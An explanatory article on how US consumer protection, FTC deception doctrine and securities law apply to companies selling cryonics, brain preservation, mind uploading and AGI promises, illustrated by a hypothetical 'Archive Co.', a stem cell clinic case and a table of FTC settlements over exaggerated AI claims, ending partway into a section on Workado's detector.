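# Consumer protection law and companies that sell speculative AI futures

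## What is being sold and which laws apply

Consumer protection law forbids sellers from misleading buyers. Most disputes under it concern things a buyer can test soon after paying, such as a pill that does not lower cholesterol or a laptop with less memory than advertised. To attract money or customers, some companies instead make claims about future capabilities, which are statements that a technology will or may do something it cannot do yet. Examples include reviving a preserved brain, copying a mind into a computer, and building an AI system as capable as a person in all areas. No single American statute governs such claims, so anyone who wants to challenge one, or make one safely, has to use general rules on deception, securities fraud and licensed trades.

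### The technologies

Cryonics is the storage of a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. According to *Rest in Freeze*, a law-journal note on the industry (Mohammed, 2024), technicians restart the circulation mechanically and cool the body after the pronouncement of death. They then wash out the blood, replace the body's water with a cryoprotectant (a mixture that keeps ice from forming) and bring the temperature down to about −120°C. Nobody has revived a person stored this way. Mullock and Romanis (2023) call waking the dead after cryopreservation "science fiction", but say that interest in buying cryopreservation is growing.

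Brain preservation is the broader term for any method of fixing or cooling a brain so that its structure lasts. Cryonics relies on cold, while chemical fixation uses compounds called aldehydes to hold the brain's proteins in place. Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit in Oregon, fixes the brain and keeps it in fluid at refrigerator temperature. Nectome, a company that also works in Oregon, combines fixative, cryoprotectant and storage at −32°C. Its founder announced the offer in March 2026 in *Less Dead*, writing that Nectome cannot yet revive anyone but has evidence that its method keeps all the information a revival would need (Song, 2026).

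Mind uploading would mean reconstructing a person's mind in a computer from a record of their brain. Nobody has done this, and work on animals has not gone beyond the fruit fly. In 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly steered by a simplified model of a real fly's brain wiring. Song, who helped found Eon and advises it, conceded to sceptics that this was only a partial upload.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though companies define it differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The definition matters legally because nobody can say whether a company delivered AGI by its stated date without settling what the company meant by AGI when it made the promise.

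### Four kinds of transaction

A customer of a cryonics or brain-preservation provider buys a service now for a benefit that would come decades later, if at all. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a nonprofit in Arizona, is the oldest and largest American provider. Mohammed gives its average price as $200,000 for a whole body and around $80,000 for a head, and about 90% of members pay through life insurance that names Alcor as beneficiary. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for a whole body, and in most cases the organisation will accept payment after the procedure.

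Nectome, by contrast, sells transferable preservations in advance. In the discussion under *Less Dead*, one prospective buyer put the pre-sale price at $100,000, and the company acknowledged that it had not yet preserved anyone. Its first customers were therefore paying for two future events: a procedure the company had not yet performed on a person, and a revival that nobody knows how to perform.

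When a company sells a product on features to come, the buyer at least gets something that works on the day of purchase, such as a phone or a car. The seller promises that a software update will later add the AI feature that helped to justify the price. The wait is months or years, and the buyer will still be around when it ends.

An investor in a company that promises AGI buys something different, a share that can pay off even if AGI never arrives, provided expectations raise the price and the investor sells in time. The share can also fail to pay off if a competitor is the one that develops AGI. The company's statements about AGI matter to investors mainly because they move the share price.

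The link between promise and payment is weakest where a company sells an ordinary subscription while talking publicly about AGI. The subscriber gets a chatbot with its current capabilities, while the company's executives give interviews and publish essays about what their systems will do in three years. Some subscribers pay partly because of these predictions, and others have never heard them. Some of the predictions are meant for legislators or future employees and don't directly sell anything.

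A company might make the same statement, such as "We expect to build AGI by 2029", in several of these settings, including a share offering, a subscription page and a speech to a parliament. Different people could challenge it in each setting, and they would have to prove different things.

### Who can act

| Who acts | Whom the rules protect | What the challenger must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
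| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumers, including business customers | A material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable buyer, or an unfair practice that causes substantial injury | Order to stop, injunction, refunds through a further lawsuit, penalties for breaking an order |
| State attorneys general | The state's consumers | A deceptive or unfair practice under the state's own statute | Injunction, refunds, civil penalties |
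| Private buyers under state law | Themselves, or a class of buyers | Usually deception and a resulting loss | Damages, in some states multiplied, and legal fees |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Investors | A material misstatement or omission connected with a security, often with intent or recklessness | Penalties, surrender of profits, bans on serving as a company officer |
| Shareholders | Themselves, or a class of investors | The same, with intent or recklessness, reliance and a resulting loss | Damages |
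| State licensing boards | Users of a licensed trade | A breach of the licensing rules, or work without a license | Fines, loss of license, order to stop |
| National Advertising Division (NAD) | Consumers and competitors | Little: the advertiser must support its claim | A recommendation without legal force |

The FTC has the widest reach of these. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the agency applies it to sales between businesses as well as to households. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), a law-firm survey, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. Many of the most recent cases concerned claims made to other businesses.

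Getting money out of an offender is harder. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), it can seek an order to stop from its administrative judge or an injunction from a federal court. Either way, a company that breaks Section 5 for the first time generally pays no fine. The FTC can seek penalties if a company breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule, or does something it knows the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case. To get refunds after an administrative order, the FTC has to sue again and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". It also used to win refunds under the injunction statute, until the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the statute doesn't allow them. If respectable neuroscientists support a preservation company, the FTC might win a case over its advertising but fail to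 get refunds for its customers.

The FTC Act covers a corporation only if it carries on business for its own profit "or that of its members". Alcor and Sparks are nonprofits, so the FTC's power over them is open to argument. Nectome describes itself as a company and cannot make the same argument. It also accepts customers from abroad, and Section 5 covers foreign commerce where material conduct takes place in the United States. According to the U.S. Code, that foreign coverage expires on September 30, 2027 unless Congress renews it.

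Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they rely on state consumer protection statutes. Every state has such statutes, but they differ considerably in whom they cover and what a plaintiff can recover. State attorneys general also enforce them, and because they supervise charities too, they may be able to act against a nonprofit provider when the FTC cannot.

The antifraud provisions of securities law cover statements made to investors, in private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC has treated false statements about AI as a breach of those provisions since 2024, and Fleischaker reports several shareholder class actions over AI washing in 2026. Shareholders have to show that investors relied on the false statement, but the SEC does not, which is one reason the two kinds of case can end differently on the same facts.

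Licensing boards matter mostly for cryonics, because it involves handling and storing a body. Mohammed searched a legal database for state and federal statutes that mention cryonics and found none. A board that wants to intervene must argue that a cryonics provider is in effect running a funeral business or a cemetery.

The NAD, run by the nonprofit BBB National Programs, is a self-regulatory body for the advertising industry. Companies can ignore its recommendations, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers read them. One fault it has repeatedly found in AI advertising is marketing a feature as available before its release.

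### What a settlement is worth as precedent

Much of the FTC's record consists of consent orders, which are settlements with a regulator that bind the company, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. By signing, the company gives up its right to go to court over the agreement. The Commission normally takes public comment for thirty days and then decides whether to make the order final. Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, observes that the agency has increasingly relied on such settlements over the past two or three decades. An order usually lasts twenty years, and each violation can bring a civil penalty. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) attacks the length of the term from the defense side.

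A consent order proves much less for everyone outside the settlement. A litigated case leaves evidence, findings of fact and conclusions of law, but the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual* warns staff that a consent order may leave only the settlement papers. *Johnson Products Company v. Federal Trade Commission* quotes the Supreme Court's description of consent decrees as part contract and part judicial decree. When the hotel company Wyndham fought the FTC over data security in 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with Wyndham that the agency's earlier consent orders were "of little use" for learning what Section 5 specifically requires, as JD Supra reports.

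Once the FTC has won a contested administrative case and the order is final, it can seek penalties from any other company that does the same thing knowing it to be unlawful. The U.S. Code excludes consent orders from that power. A contested ruling against one company selling mind uploads could therefore expose competitors to penalties if they knew of the ruling, while a settlement on identical terms would bind only the company that signed it.

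The FTC can also set aside its consent orders. In December 2024 it finalized one that barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews. The Commission set that order aside on December 22, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives as the main reason that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. The complaint had not changed, but the Commission's membership had, and Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024, had become chairman. A White House plan had also instructed the agency to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI.

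The Commission can also reopen litigated orders, but in Rytr's case it had no findings of its own to contradict. The reversal offers little protection to a company that exaggerates, because the case was about what customers might do with the tool. The FTC promised in its announcement of the reversal to keep pursuing those who deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

### A promise that may outlast the buyer

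Any of these bodies that hears a deception complaint will ask whether the statement was misleading when the company made it. A failed forecast was not necessarily deceptive, though a forecast may have been deceptive even if it comes true, if the company had nothing to support it at the time. With most products, a later failure still helps the challenger because customers complain and a lawsuit can bring out documents about what the seller knew.

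Cryonics takes most of that away. The customer is dead before the main service begins, and revival can never be shown to have failed, because the provider can always say that the science needs more time. In the discussion under *Less Dead*, Nectome described a plan to set aside enough money with each preservation for a hundred years of storage. *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026) mentions Garret Smyth, who forty years ago became the first person in the United Kingdom to sign up, and for whom the promise is still untested.

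Forecasts of AGI can be checked sooner. If a company names a year, most of its customers and shareholders will live to see whether it was right, although the company may have changed its definition of AGI by then.

When nobody can wait for the outcome, a challenge has to start from what the company claims about the present. In the announcement, Song admits that Nectome cannot yet revive anyone, which warns buyers about the future. But Song also says that Nectome's method already preserves all the information revival would need. That is a claim about what the company can do today, so a regulator could ask for the evidence now.

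## What a claim about the future promises and what evidence it needs

The FTC applies the same deception test to a promise about 2060 as to a claim about an ordinary product. The Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), originally a letter to Congress, sets out the test. A seller's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what that consumer buys or does.

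Nobody has to prove that a particular buyer believed the claim, or that the seller meant to deceive. *Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2024), on a group of companies that sold stem cell injections, notes that good faith is no defense. So a founder who sincerely expects to be revived can still break the law by advertising revival.

To illustrate the test, suppose that a company called Archive Co. sells a "mind archive" for $50,000, payable in advance. When a client dies, the staff treat the brain with chemicals to prevent decay and store it, in the hope that someone will later scan it and run the client's mind on a computer. The company's web page shows a family at breakfast under the headline "Revival by 2060". Further down, the company says "Our process preserves every connection in your brain. Tests prove it", "Our chief scientist believes that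 most of today's clients will wake up" and "The greatest adventure of all". At the bottom, it adds in small gray type, "We do not guarantee revival, which depends on future technology."

### Step 1: Work out the overall impression

The overall impression is what the whole page, including its pictures, conveys to readers. When a company states a claim expressly, its words establish the meaning. If a claim is only implied, the FTC examines the whole document, including which phrases appear next to each other. If the meaning is still unclear, the FTC turns to surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony.

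Phrases placed together can imply a claim that none of them makes alone. Listerine's label did this by putting "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly above a line about bad breath, colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the maker had told buyers the mouthwash would prevent or cure colds. Archive Co. has similarly put "Tests prove it" on the same page as "Revival by 2060". Its tests concern preservation, but a hurried reader could easily take them as support for revival.

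Reasonable people could take the headline to mean that Archive Co. promises to revive them, that it probably will, or only that it has a serious chance of doing so. If an advertisement has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC counts a practice as deceptive even if it misleads only "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", though it doesn't specify a percentage.

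A seller is not liable for every misunderstanding of its claims. In a 1963 decision, the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker doesn't deceive anyone by selling it under that name. Similarly, Archive Co. would not be liable because a reader expected it to bring back a grandfather who had been cremated.

Whether a claim is deceptive can depend on its audience. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its example is the terminally ill, who may be especially open to exaggerated claims of a cure. In a case from the 1970s, its complaint concerned seriously ill people who might spend large sums and travel for an "operation" that did not exist. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors, however, by what doctors know. If Archive Co. gave the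 same pitch in a hospice and at a neuroscience conference, it might deceive only the hospice audience.

### Step 2: Separate fact, prediction, opinion and puffery

Once the overall impression is clear, the next job is to sort the individual statements, because the law treats them differently.

| Archive Co.'s words | Kind of statement | What a buyer may infer about the present |
|---|---|---|
| "Our process preserves every connection in your brain" | Present fact | The company has examined brains after the process and found the connections intact |
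| "Tests prove it" | Present fact about the evidence | Tests exist, they apply to human brains and they settle the question |
| "Revival by 2060" | Prediction | There is a plausible route to revival, and the company has grounds for the date |
| "Our chief scientist believes that most of today's clients will wake up" | Opinion | The scientist holds this belief, is qualified to judge and has a basis for it |
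| "The greatest adventure of all" | Puffery | Nothing definite |

The present facts, such as Nectome's claim about what its method preserves, are the easiest to challenge, because they are true or false now.

Puffery is praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. But context can turn a vague phrase into a claim. The company Jay Norris described a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others. "Revival by 2060" is much more definite than "electronic miracle" because it names a result and a year.

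The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia stated that there is no "extravagance defense," under which a seller could argue that its promise deceived nobody because no sensible person could believe it. Archive Co. might try this bolder argument, but it would struggle to show that nobody took its offer seriously if a customer had paid it $50,000.

Opinions have more protection. The FTC generally will not bring an advertising case over an honestly stated opinion if consumers understand where it comes from and how far it can be trusted. It will act if the speaker does not hold the opinion, misstates their qualifications or their basis for it, or speaks in such a way that listeners reasonably hear a statement of fact. It also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, on the ground that buyers are entitled to rely on experts. Adding "our chief scientist believes"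 therefore gives Archive Co. less cover than it might expect. (Investors have a separate body of law on opinions.)

The Policy Statement has no rule specifically for predictions, so the practical method is to look for the present facts that a prediction implies. Someone who tells a traveler that the 9:40 train will reach Boston by noon also implies that there is a 9:40 train and that they have seen a timetable. If they invented the train, the traveler can complain without waiting to see whether the prediction comes true.

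In the same way, Archive Co.'s headline implies that a method of revival exists at least in outline, that the company knows of no fatal obstacle, and that it has some factual basis for choosing 2060. Suppose an internal email shows that the marketing department picked the year because 2080 did badly with focus groups. Then the implied claim that the date had a factual basis was false on the day the page went up, whatever happens in 2060.

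A company could argue that a forecast makes no objective claim about its product and so doesn't imply that the company has grounds for it. That argument is fair for a remark such as "the future is bright", but much weaker when the forecast is the reason to buy. Australian law avoids this dispute by expressly treating a forecast made without reasonable grounds as misleading, while an American challenger has to show that the forecast implied such grounds.

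### Step 3: Ask what the disclaimer changes

Archive Co.'s lawyers would point to the gray line at the foot of the page, but many readers will never see it. When the grocery chain Giant Food relied on a fine-print disclaimer, the FTC accepted a finding that very few people, if any, would read it.

Putting a disclosure where customers must read it can help. In one case, the FTC decided that the body of an advertisement had corrected a possibly misleading headline about a contest, because nobody could enter without reading the body. Archive Co. might likewise make every client read and sign a page on the uncertainties before paying. But the headline could still be illegal, because a seller can break the law by attracting a customer through deception even if the customer learns the truth before buying. Salespeople can also undermine a written warning. The car dealer Peacock Buick had contracts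 stating that credit life insurance was optional, but its salespeople persuaded some customers to ignore that, and the FTC refused to accept the contracts as a defense.

The disclaimer "We do not guarantee revival" means only that the chance of revival is below 100%. The chance could be 95% or 5%, and a buyer who has just read "Revival by 2060" will probably assume it is closer to 95%. Listerine's maker similarly conceded that the product could not absolutely prevent colds, but then promised fewer of them. The FTC held that the concession did not correct the false message.

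A disclaimer also fails if it contradicts the headline. Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc*, described advertisements for fuel cards that offered businesses savings on every gallon. One promoted a five-cent discount and named six big fuel brands where the card worked, including Chevron and Texaco, but tiny print at the bottom excluded purchases at all six from the discount. According to the FTC's analyst, buyers of one card advertised as saving five cents a gallon saved an average of 0.1 cents. The appeals court upheld the judgment against the company on all five counts. *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear, Conspicuous Disclosure*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, concludes from this ruling and FTC guidance that even a clear and conspicuous disclosure should not contradict the main claim.

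A qualification may still save a bold headline. In 1976 a federal appeals court reversed the FTC, which had insisted that no qualification could cure the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". Archive Co. would have a respectable defense if it wrote, in type as large as the headline, "Nobody can do this today, and we think it will probably not happen by 2060", because that would change the ad's overall impression.

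Some sellers would rather offer a guarantee than evidence. Suppose Archive Co. promised to return the $50,000 if it had not revived the client by 2060. The FTC does not accept a money-back guarantee as a defense to deception. In a case against Sears, it reasoned that a refund does not compensate buyers for the time and expense of returning a large appliance. Getting a refund from Archive Co. would be even harder, because the client would be dead and an heir would have to find the contract three decades later. The FTC may consider whether a company honors its guarantee when deciding whether to sue, but nobody can check in 2026 whether Archive Co. will honor a promise due in 2060.

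The disclaimer also does not apply to the claim "Our process preserves every connection in your brain". A company cannot use uncertainty about future technology to excuse a false statement about what its staff can do now.

### Step 4: Ask whether the claim is material

Materiality is usually quick to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something it thinks buyers don't care about. It also presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics are material, and it has found information about a product's purpose, effectiveness and cost to be material. Revival is the purpose of a mind archive, since few people would pay $50,000 just to have their brain stored.

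Omissions can be material too. Archive Co. has not told its readers that nobody has ever revived a preserved brain or (let us suppose) that it has never used its process on a human. The FTC presumes an omission is material when the seller knew or should have known that an ordinary buyer would need the missing information to evaluate the product.

Whether the date matters to buyers is more debatable. An early date makes the whole project look closer to success and shortens the period for which the storage has to survive, and some buyers will hope to see people they know. Archive Co. could argue that waking in 2160 rather than 2060 would make no difference to its clients, since they would be dead until then. The FTC does consider evidence against its presumptions, and a survey of buyers might support the company.

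The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, so it does not have to decide whether wanting a computer copy of oneself is sensible. A buyer who would accept a small chance of revival is entitled to make that choice with accurate information.

Archive Co.'s product also makes the company a more natural target for the FTC. The agency is cautious about bringing cases over cheap, frequently purchased goods that buyers can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who wants repeat business has little to gain from lying. That incentive to be honest is weaker for Archive Co., which charges $50,000, sells to each client once, and will never receive a bad review from a client.

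### Step 5: Ask for the evidence

A challenger can prove that a claim was likely to mislead by showing either that it was false or that the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis for it. Nobody can show in 2026 that revival will not happen by 2060, so a challenge to the headline would almost have to rely on the second argument.

The rule that a company needs support for a product claim before making it goes back to the FTC's 1972 *Pfizer* decision. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC declared this rule after Pfizer advertised that a sunburn product would anesthetize nerves in sensitive skin. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, points out that a company without a reasonable basis would break the law even if its claim turned out to be true. The FTC also applied the principle to advertisements that had not misled anyone about scientific testing.

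The FTC kept the rule in a later policy statement on substantiation, which means the evidence an advertiser must hold before making a factual claim. Its reasoning is that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. How much evidence is enough depends on six factors from *Pfizer*:

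- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For Archive Co., these factors conflict. A false claim could cost a dying person $50,000 that would otherwise have gone to their family, which is a reason to require strong evidence. But if the claim is true, the service could be worth more to the buyer than almost anything else on sale, so there is also reason to let the company advertise before its evidence is perfect. The cost of getting evidence depends on the claim. The company can preserve a brain and examine samples under an electron microscope for far less than it hopes to earn, so it has little excuse for skipping that work, but it can't buy a demonstration of revival at any price.

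For health claims, courts require at least "competent and reliable scientific evidence". FTC orders commonly define this as tests, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Customer testimonials and a founder's enthusiasm don't meet that standard. Archive Co. could deny that it makes health claims, since its clients are dead and it treats no disease. A challenger would answer that the company is selling the effect of a procedure on the human brain. Even if Archive Co. won that argument, it might still need scientific evidence, because the *Pfizer* factors include what experts consider reasonable, and neuroscientists would surely expect such evidence for a claim about every connection in a brain.

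An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for its claims, which the six factors determine. If it writes "tests prove" or "studies show", it must also have at least the level of support it advertises. Suppose that Archive Co. has excellent images from six pigs whose brains it preserved within minutes of death. These might be a reasonable basis for saying that the process works well in pigs. They don't prove that it preserves every connection in the brain of a person who died overnight and wasn't found until morning. If the company's web page says "tests prove it" about that second claim, the company is promising evidence it doesn't have.

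The evidence must exist before the advertisement appears. The FTC will not let a company make up for missing evidence with entirely new research, but it may consider later findings when it decides whether to sue, how good the original evidence was, or how broad an order should be. For example, if a laboratory revived one of Archive Co.'s clients in 2055, the FTC might see little point in suing over the 2026 headline.

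### What a 6% chance can support

Suppose Archive Co. tries to do this properly. It lists four steps that would have to go right and assigns a probability to each. All the numbers are invented.

1. Its staff reach the client in time and preserve the brain well: 0.8.
2. The preserved structure contains what makes the client the person they are: 0.5.
3. By 2060 someone can read that structure and run the mind on a computer: 0.3.
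4. The archive still exists, and someone is willing to pay for the revival: 0.5.

All four have to happen, so the company multiplies their probabilities: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. Each figure could sound reasonable on its own in a sales meeting.

The multiplication is valid only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last figure must therefore be the chance that the archive survives and finds the money if the technology works. That is probably higher than its general chance of surviving, because working technology would attract customers and investors. If the general chance were 0.3 and the company mistakenly used it, the result would be 3.6%, which is too low. Leaving out a step would make the result too high. For example, if the company also needed legal permission to run the copy, and the chance of getting it were 0.5, the original total would fall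 by half to 3%.

The company should also test how much the result depends on its least certain number, surely the 0.3 for technology. Changing that number to 0.05 gives a total of 1%, and changing it to 0.6 gives 12%. Even if the technology were certain to arrive by 2060, the total would be only 20%, because the other three steps would still be uncertain. So Archive Co. could not defend its headline just by citing rapid progress in computing.

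The FTC's policy statements set no minimum probability for claiming that something "may" or "could" happen. The judgments below apply the general test to a 6% chance.

| Possible wording | Could a 6% chance support it? |
|---|---|
| "Revival by 2060" | No. Reasonable buyers will take it as a promise, or at least as the likely outcome. |
| "We expect to revive you by 2060" | No. People expect what they think will probably happen, and the company thinks that it probably won't. |
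| "Revival may be possible by 2060" | Doubtful. It is literally true, but someone asked for $50,000 may assume much better odds. |
| "We think revival by 2060 is unlikely. Our rough guess is 6%, and here is how we reached it." | Yes, if the company believes the figure and has described its basis honestly. |
| "Nobody can revive a preserved brain. We will store yours in case that changes." | Yes, as far as revival goes. The company still needs evidence that it can store a brain for decades. |

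Without the words "rough guess," the 6% in that table would look like a measurement. If Archive Co.'s staff made up the four inputs, presenting the result as a scientific estimate would misstate the basis of an opinion, and the FTC can act against that.

### The stem cell case

The closest health precedent is the 2021 case that the FTC and the state of Georgia brought against the Stem Cell Institute of America, two related companies, and the leaders of all three. Steven Peyroux, a chiropractor, owned the companies and had founded the institute with Brent Detelich, a former chiropractor. One company ran a clinic that injected patients with products derived from birth tissue, and the other two taught other clinics how to sell the same treatment.

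The companies advertised in newspapers and on postcards, television and YouTube, and invited people to free seminars. They offered relief from knee pain, arthritis and nerve damage without surgery, sometimes after a single injection. They claimed an "80% Success rate!" on one postcard and described the therapies as clinically proven in a video. A training video taught salespeople how to respond when a patient asked for more data. They were to mention that published studies existed, then suggest that the patient should really be asking what results the clinic had seen in people with similar knees.

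The clinic typically charged around $5,000 per joint. Between 2017 and 2019, at least 485 people paid it a total of $3,350,416, an average of about $6,900 each, and 335 of them were 60 or older.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia followed the same steps as the analysis of Archive Co. It found that the advertisements gave the overall impression that stem cell therapy could treat the listed conditions and was better than surgery, steroid injections or painkillers. The FTC's expert, stem cell biologist Sean Morrison, reviewed the products, searched for published clinical studies of them, and found no competent and reliable scientific evidence for either claim. The defendants offered no expert or clinical study in reply. The claims were material because they concerned health and helped to sell an expensive treatment. In March 2024 the judge ruled against the defendants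 on every count without a trial.

The companies had also advertised the treatment as approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The government proved this false with a letter and affidavit from the FDA stating that it had never reviewed or approved the program. A preservation company that exaggerated an official approval or scientific endorsement would be vulnerable to the same kind of proof, and nobody would need to argue about the future.

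Two orders followed on December 26, 2024. According to the FTC, one permanently bans the defendants from marketing or selling any regenerative medicine treatment. The other, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Monetary Relief* (2024), awards money only under Georgia law because of the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling on refunds. The judge started from the full $3,350,416, subtracted $40,270 that the clinic had already returned to six customers, and ordered Peyroux and Detelich to pay the remaining $3,310,146 for the other 479 customers. Civil penalties of $1,845,000 brought the total to $5,155,146. The state had asked for $17,780,416.

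Peyroux and Detelich had to pay personally because they knew about the advertising and had taken part in it by giving seminars and approving advertisements. A founder who writes a company's announcements would be in a similar position. The FTC must, however, prove that the person had some knowledge of the practice. In the fuel card case, it had not yet done so for one count against the chief executive, so the appeals court sent that count back to the lower court.

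The case is a good guide to how a court would treat an expensive, unproven procedure that a company sells to older people by appealing to their hopes, but it has two limits. The defendants put up hardly any factual defense, so the judge never had to choose between rival experts. The injections were also supposed to work within the patient's lifetime. When the defendants argued that the state had not shown harm to each of the 485 customers, the judge answered that the customers had paid large sums for a treatment that did not work as promised. Archive Co.'s clients could not yet say the same about revival, though they could say it about preservation if an examination of stored brains found them poorly preserved.

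### Whether evidence about the future can exist

Archive Co. could object that nobody has evidence of an event in 2060, so a legal duty to hold evidence amounts to a ban on selling anything that depends on the distant future. Early customers often pay for the research that makes a technology work. A dying person with no other chance of survival might rationally pay for a 6% chance.

Archive Co. cannot prove today that a revival will happen, but most of what must come before it can be checked now. The company can test its preservation by sending samples from human brains, including those it reached late, to a laboratory that has no stake in the result. An outsider can judge the safety of its storage by inspecting its contracts, its reserves and the record of similar organizations. Research on how brains store memories provides some evidence about whether a person could be recovered from preserved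 brain structure, although only a successful revival would settle that question.

The reply is weakest on when the technology will arrive. Archive Co. would have to rely on trends in scanning and computing and on the forecasts of experts, who may disagree by a century. This is hard to call competent and reliable scientific evidence, because no profession has a method known to forecast mind uploading accurately. But the amount of evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. Thin evidence can support a modest statement, such as "some researchers think this could happen by 2060, and many do not", if that is true. The company can still sell the dying customer the 6% chance, as long as it doesn't present it as a likely outcome.

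A regulator must show that the company lacked a reasonable basis, and it will not win as easily as the government did in the stem cell case if respected neuroscientists testify on both sides. It would do better to start with the claims "every connection" and "tests prove it". The FTC can send the company a confidential request for its evidence on those claims, then a formal demand if the company does not cooperate.

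## What the FTC has decided about AI claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three of the cases were against companies selling online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. Another was against the AI writing assistant Rytr, and the Commission later set aside its order in that case. The fifth, against DoNotPay, is the best starting point for judging a claim about what an AI system can do.

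DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and produce "perfectly valid legal documents in no time". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and hired no attorneys to check the output. It also claimed it could search a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

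DoNotPay had also forecast that it would "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence". The FTC quoted that line when it announced the case, but the charges it later summarized, in letters to people who had commented on the settlement, were all about the service then on sale, not the forecast. The FTC listed an unsubstantiated claim that the service operated like a human lawyer, and false or misleading claims about the website check and about features that a subscription did not include.

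Under the order, DoNotPay may still sell an AI lawyer, and may advertise that it performs like a human lawyer if it has the evidence. A company with a much better model could make the same claim today if it had compared its model with human lawyers.

### Seven settlements

The FTC settled all seven cases below, so the columns on the product and the missing evidence give the agency's allegations, which no court tested at trial.

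| Company and latest status | Claim | What the product did | Evidence missing | Money | Conduct banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay: final order, January 2025 | Its AI does a human lawyer's work | Produced legal documents and advice of untested quality | Any comparison with a lawyer's work | $193,000 | Claiming to perform like a human professional without evidence |
| Evolv: court order, December 2024 | Its scanners detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% | Missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles | Adequate support for finding every weapon and beating metal detectors | No payment, but some schools could cancel contracts | Misrepresenting detection, accuracy, speed, costs, testing or use of AI |
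| IntelliVision: final order, January 2025 | Its face recognition has no gender or racial bias and learned from millions of faces | Learned from images of about 100,000 people | Support for the accuracy and bias claims | None | Misrepresenting accuracy, or performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones |
| Workado: final order, August 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text is "98 percent" accurate | Scored 53% on general-purpose text | Tests on the kinds of text customers would check | None | Accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence |
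| Growth Cave: settled January 2026 | Its software would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course | Left users to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand | None needed, since using the software disproved the claim | The co-CEOs must sell assets worth millions | Selling business opportunities or credit repair; misrepresenting that AI will raise profits |
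| Air AI: settled March 2026 | Its "conversational AI" can replace customer service staff and help buyers earn large sums | Came with coaching, support services and licenses to resell them | Adequate support for the earnings claims | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 is payable | Selling business opportunities; unsupported earnings claims |
| Cox Media Group and two suppliers: final orders, August 2026 | AI listens through smart devices and finds nearby buyers, who have agreed to this | Resold email lists from data brokers | Any voice data or consent | $930,000 | Misrepresenting marketing services, voice data, consent or geographic targeting |

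The FTC announced the Air AI order as a proposal, and the website Tech Jack Solutions dates the final settlement to April 13, 2026. The Cox orders became final on August 27. Cox is the only AI case among the federal actions in the law firm Wiley's *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)* (2026).

In October 2026 the FTC began sending more than $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI (*FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers*, 2026). The case was about how much cash Cleo's app would advance, how soon the money would arrive and how hard it was to cancel, and the FTC did not accuse the company of exaggerating its AI.

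### How the FTC attacked the performance claims

Workado's case has the clearest numbers. A detector that is 98% accurate makes 2 mistakes in 100 texts, while one that is 53% accurate makes 47, little better than tossing a coin. The company had claimed the detector's accuracy held across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). It also said it had developed the detector with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

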